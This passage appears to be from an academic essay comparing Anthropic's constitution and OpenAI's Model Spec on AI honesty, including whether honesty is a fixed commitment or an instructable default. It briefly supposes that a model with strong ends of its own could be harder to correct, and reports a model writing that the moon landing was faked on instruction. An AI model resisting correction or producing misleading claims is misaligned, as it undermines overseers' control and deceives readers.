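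But Anthropic does not want the model to be honest only when these grounds apply. It says that Claude's honesty should not depend on its reasoning about the value of honesty, although it hopes Claude will see that value too. This is close to what Queloz calls self-effacing functionality, since the trait is useful partly because the model does not ask each time whether it is. The explanatory connection is hard to establish for human societies, but here it would be documented, because the developers wrote down why they wanted the trait before they trained for it. Those documents do not show whether the training has produced the trait.

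Under the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should also not mislead users, whether by making false statements or by leaving out something important. It may offer pleasantries, such as saying that it is doing well, but not white lies that turn into flattery or work against the user. However, the rule against lying is a default that explicit instructions can change. For example, a user may ask the assistant to lie to them. This exception is less concerning because users who ask for lies are hardly deceived by them.

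The Model Spec's reasons have more to do with the user's freedom. It compares the assistant to a high-integrity employee who helps people make their own decisions, and it expresses concern that AI systems could steer the people who use them. It also tells the assistant not to pursue goals as ends in themselves beyond those that follow from its instructions and the Spec.

The two documents would often lead to the same answer, but they describe different attitudes to honesty. If an authorised instruction removes OpenAI's default, the assistant no longer has a reason to be honest. Anthropic wants the assistant to still have a reason not to lie, whatever its instructions. In terms of the earlier model, the constitution calls for a high *v*, while the Model Spec makes honesty part of serving the people who give the instructions. An argument for OpenAI's approach is that a system with strong ends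 of its own may be harder to correct if those ends turn out to be wrong.

Neither document shows what its developer's models are like. Sturgeon and colleagues found that training on a short written account of a character can change a model's internal activity and its behavior, so such documents could have more than a superficial effect. But Mythos 5.1 wrote that the moon landing was faked when instructed to. The constitution permits this only if readers would know that the piece was written on request and would not take it as sincere. Anthropic counts the lower score as a regression.
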